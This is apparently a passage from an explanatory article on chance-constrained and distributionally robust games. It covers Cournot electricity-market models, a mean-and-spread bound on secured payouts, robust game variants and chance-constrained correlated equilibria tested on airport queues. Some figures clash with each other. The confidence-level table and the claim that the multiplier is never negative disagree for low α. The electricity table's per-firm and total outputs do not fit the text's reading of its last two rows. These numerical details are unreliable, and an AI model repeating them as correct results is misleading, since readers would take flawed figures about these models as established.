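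Osmani and colleagues show that when the guarantees are equal, the first player gains nothing by taking the history of the game into account. When there is a gap between them, a stationary strategy, which ignores that history, is not the best the player can do.

### Electricity markets

Singh and colleagues cite two earlier models of electricity markets that used chance constraints, one with wind power and one with random demand. Companies in these models choose from a continuous range of quantities, so a theorem about finite lists of actions does not cover them. Singh and Lisser extend the theory to continuous choices in *Variational inequality formulation for the games with random payoffs*.

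In their basic model, each firm i chooses an output xᵢ, and the market price is

price = a − b(x₁ + … + xₙ) + ζ

where ζ is a random shock. The shock affects the firm's profit in proportion to its output, so the secured profit is

xᵢ[a − b(x₁ + … + xₙ) + S_α(ζ)] − cost of producing xᵢ

A cautious firm therefore behaves like a risk-neutral firm that expects the shock to equal its secured value. The shock does not have to be normally distributed, and α can be below 0.5.

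Singh and Lisser compute equilibria for five firms with a = 1, b = 2, a production cost of xᵢ² and a normal shock with mean 1 and variance 2. The table adds a risk-neutral case, average prices and average profits, which follow from the same model.

| Confidence levels | Output per firm | Total output | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 (risk-neutral) | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.57 | 0.061 |
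| All 0.6 | 0.117 | 0.586 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Two at 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.504 | 0.99 | 0.132 |
| Three at 0.7 | 0.063 | 0.504 | 0.99 | 0.058 |

The last two rows describe a single market. When all five firms become a little more cautious, they produce less and the price goes up, as it would under a cartel. Their average profits rise at their customers' expense. But when three firms become more cautious than the other two, those two expand and take most of the profit.

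In a second model, the firms sell at three places on a network and must together meet a minimum demand at each. In one example, demand at the place with the random price is 8 and the firms supply exactly that, so caution affects how much power each firm supplies there, but not the total. The two firms with α = 0.6 supply about 1.73 each, the two with α = 0.7 supply 1.57 each, and the one with α = 0.8 supplies 1.40.

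These examples use invented numbers, so they show how caution works in the model and not how large its effect is in a real market.

### When players know only part of the distribution

A firm may have good estimates of the mean and spread of its profit without knowing the distribution's shape. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained games*, Singh, Jouini and Lisser (2015) let each player value a strategy by the payout it reaches with probability α under every distribution consistent with what the player knows.

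If the player knows only the mean M and the standard deviation s, the answer follows from a standard inequality. Whatever the distribution, the probability of a payoff at least k standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this limit equal to 1 − α gives k = √(α/(1 − α)), so the secured payout is

M − √(α/(1 − α)) s

| α | Standard deviations subtracted, normal payoff | Standard deviations subtracted, unknown shape |
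|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9.95 |

At α = 0.9, the narrow option now secures 2 instead of 5.44. The best reply puts about 5% on the wide option instead of 7% and secures 2.21.

Unlike the ordinary confidence rule, this version approaches expected value as α falls towards 0, because the multiplier falls to 0 and leaves only the mean. A player with a low α can count on a lucky result if they know the distribution, but not if they know only the mean and the spread, because the large gains might be rarer than α allows. As α approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, since a payoff of unknown shape has no lowest value.

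The multiplier is never negative, so the secured payout is concave and an equilibrium exists at every level α with 0 ≤ α < 1. Players who know less about their payoffs therefore have an equilibrium at levels where players with normally distributed payoffs may not. The result also holds if the players know only a range for the means and covariances, in which case they use the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation in the range.

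Other robust games differ in what the players are unsure about or in how they measure risk. In *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2016), the players use the worst-case expected shortfall instead of a quantile. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), they are unsure about each other's strategies. Each maximises the expected payoff under the worst behaviour within a distance ε of what the others are supposed to do. Raising ε moves the solution from a Nash equilibrium in expected payoffs, at ε = 0, to von Neumann's maximin, when ε has no limit. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the choice of ε makes no difference because Nash equilibrium and maximin coincide.

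Some researchers apply the confidence level to the constraints on players' strategies. In *Distributionally Robust Equilibria over the Wasserstein Distance for Generalized Nash Game* (2025), the players share constraints, such as the capacity of a network, and must keep the chance of violating any of them below a limit under every distribution they consider possible. Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games*, do something similar for payoffs given as complex numbers, which engineers use to describe radio signals. Their test case is a transmitter trying to get a signal past a jammer. Each player's allowed strategies still form a convex set under the random constraints, so the two players' guarantees are still equal.

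### Confidence that nobody will deviate

A confidence level can also apply to the equilibrium condition itself. Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, do this for correlated equilibrium, with a coordinator as the third party who recommends actions. The players minimise their expected costs, which the coordinator can only estimate. The coordinator wants each deviation to be unprofitable with probability at least α:

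P(D + η ≤ 0) ≥ α

Here D is the player's estimated saving from deviating and η is the error in that estimate. If η is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the condition becomes D ≤ −z_α σ. The estimated loss from deviating must therefore be at least z_α σ.

In one example, two drivers reach a crossing. If both go, each has a cost of 5, and if both stop, each has a cost of 1. If only one goes, that driver's cost is −1 and the other's is 1. The coordinator tosses a coin to decide which driver goes. A driver told to go would lose 2 by stopping, and a driver told to stop would lose 4 by going. With σ = 1, the smaller margin of 2 is enough for any α up to 0.977. With σ = 2, it is enough only up to 0.84, and above that no set of recommendations meets the condition.

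The condition applies to each player separately, so the chance that all players follow their recommendations can be lower than α. If five airlines have independent errors and each airline's margin only just meets the condition at α = 0.9, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Im and colleagues tested the idea on simulated airport queues, where five airlines decide which aircraft to send towards two runways. The number of combinations doubles with each added aircraft, and with nine aircraft the full calculation exceeded the four-minute limit. Their faster method combines a limited set of equilibria in which every airline has one fixed recommendation. It stayed within the limit with up to 14 aircraft, and when costs were uncertain, airlines deviated less often than with the full method. Both methods reduced delays compared with first come, first served as traffic increased, though the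 faster one reduced them less. *Scaling Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibrium Computation for Exclusive Resource-Assignment Games* (2026) uses the same margin, z_α σ, in games where players compete for resources.

A coordinator can reduce the margin by learning more about the players' costs. According to *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026), the benefit depends on how uncertain a player's costs are, how often the coordinator makes the relevant recommendation, and how much that player's condition restricts the overall plan.

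Raising α does not always lower the total cost. In the airport simulations of *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026), airlines deviated less often when α was higher, but the coordinator had fewer plans to choose from. When the cost estimates were very uncertain, a coordinator who ignored the uncertainty sometimes had a lower total cost, although more airlines deviated.
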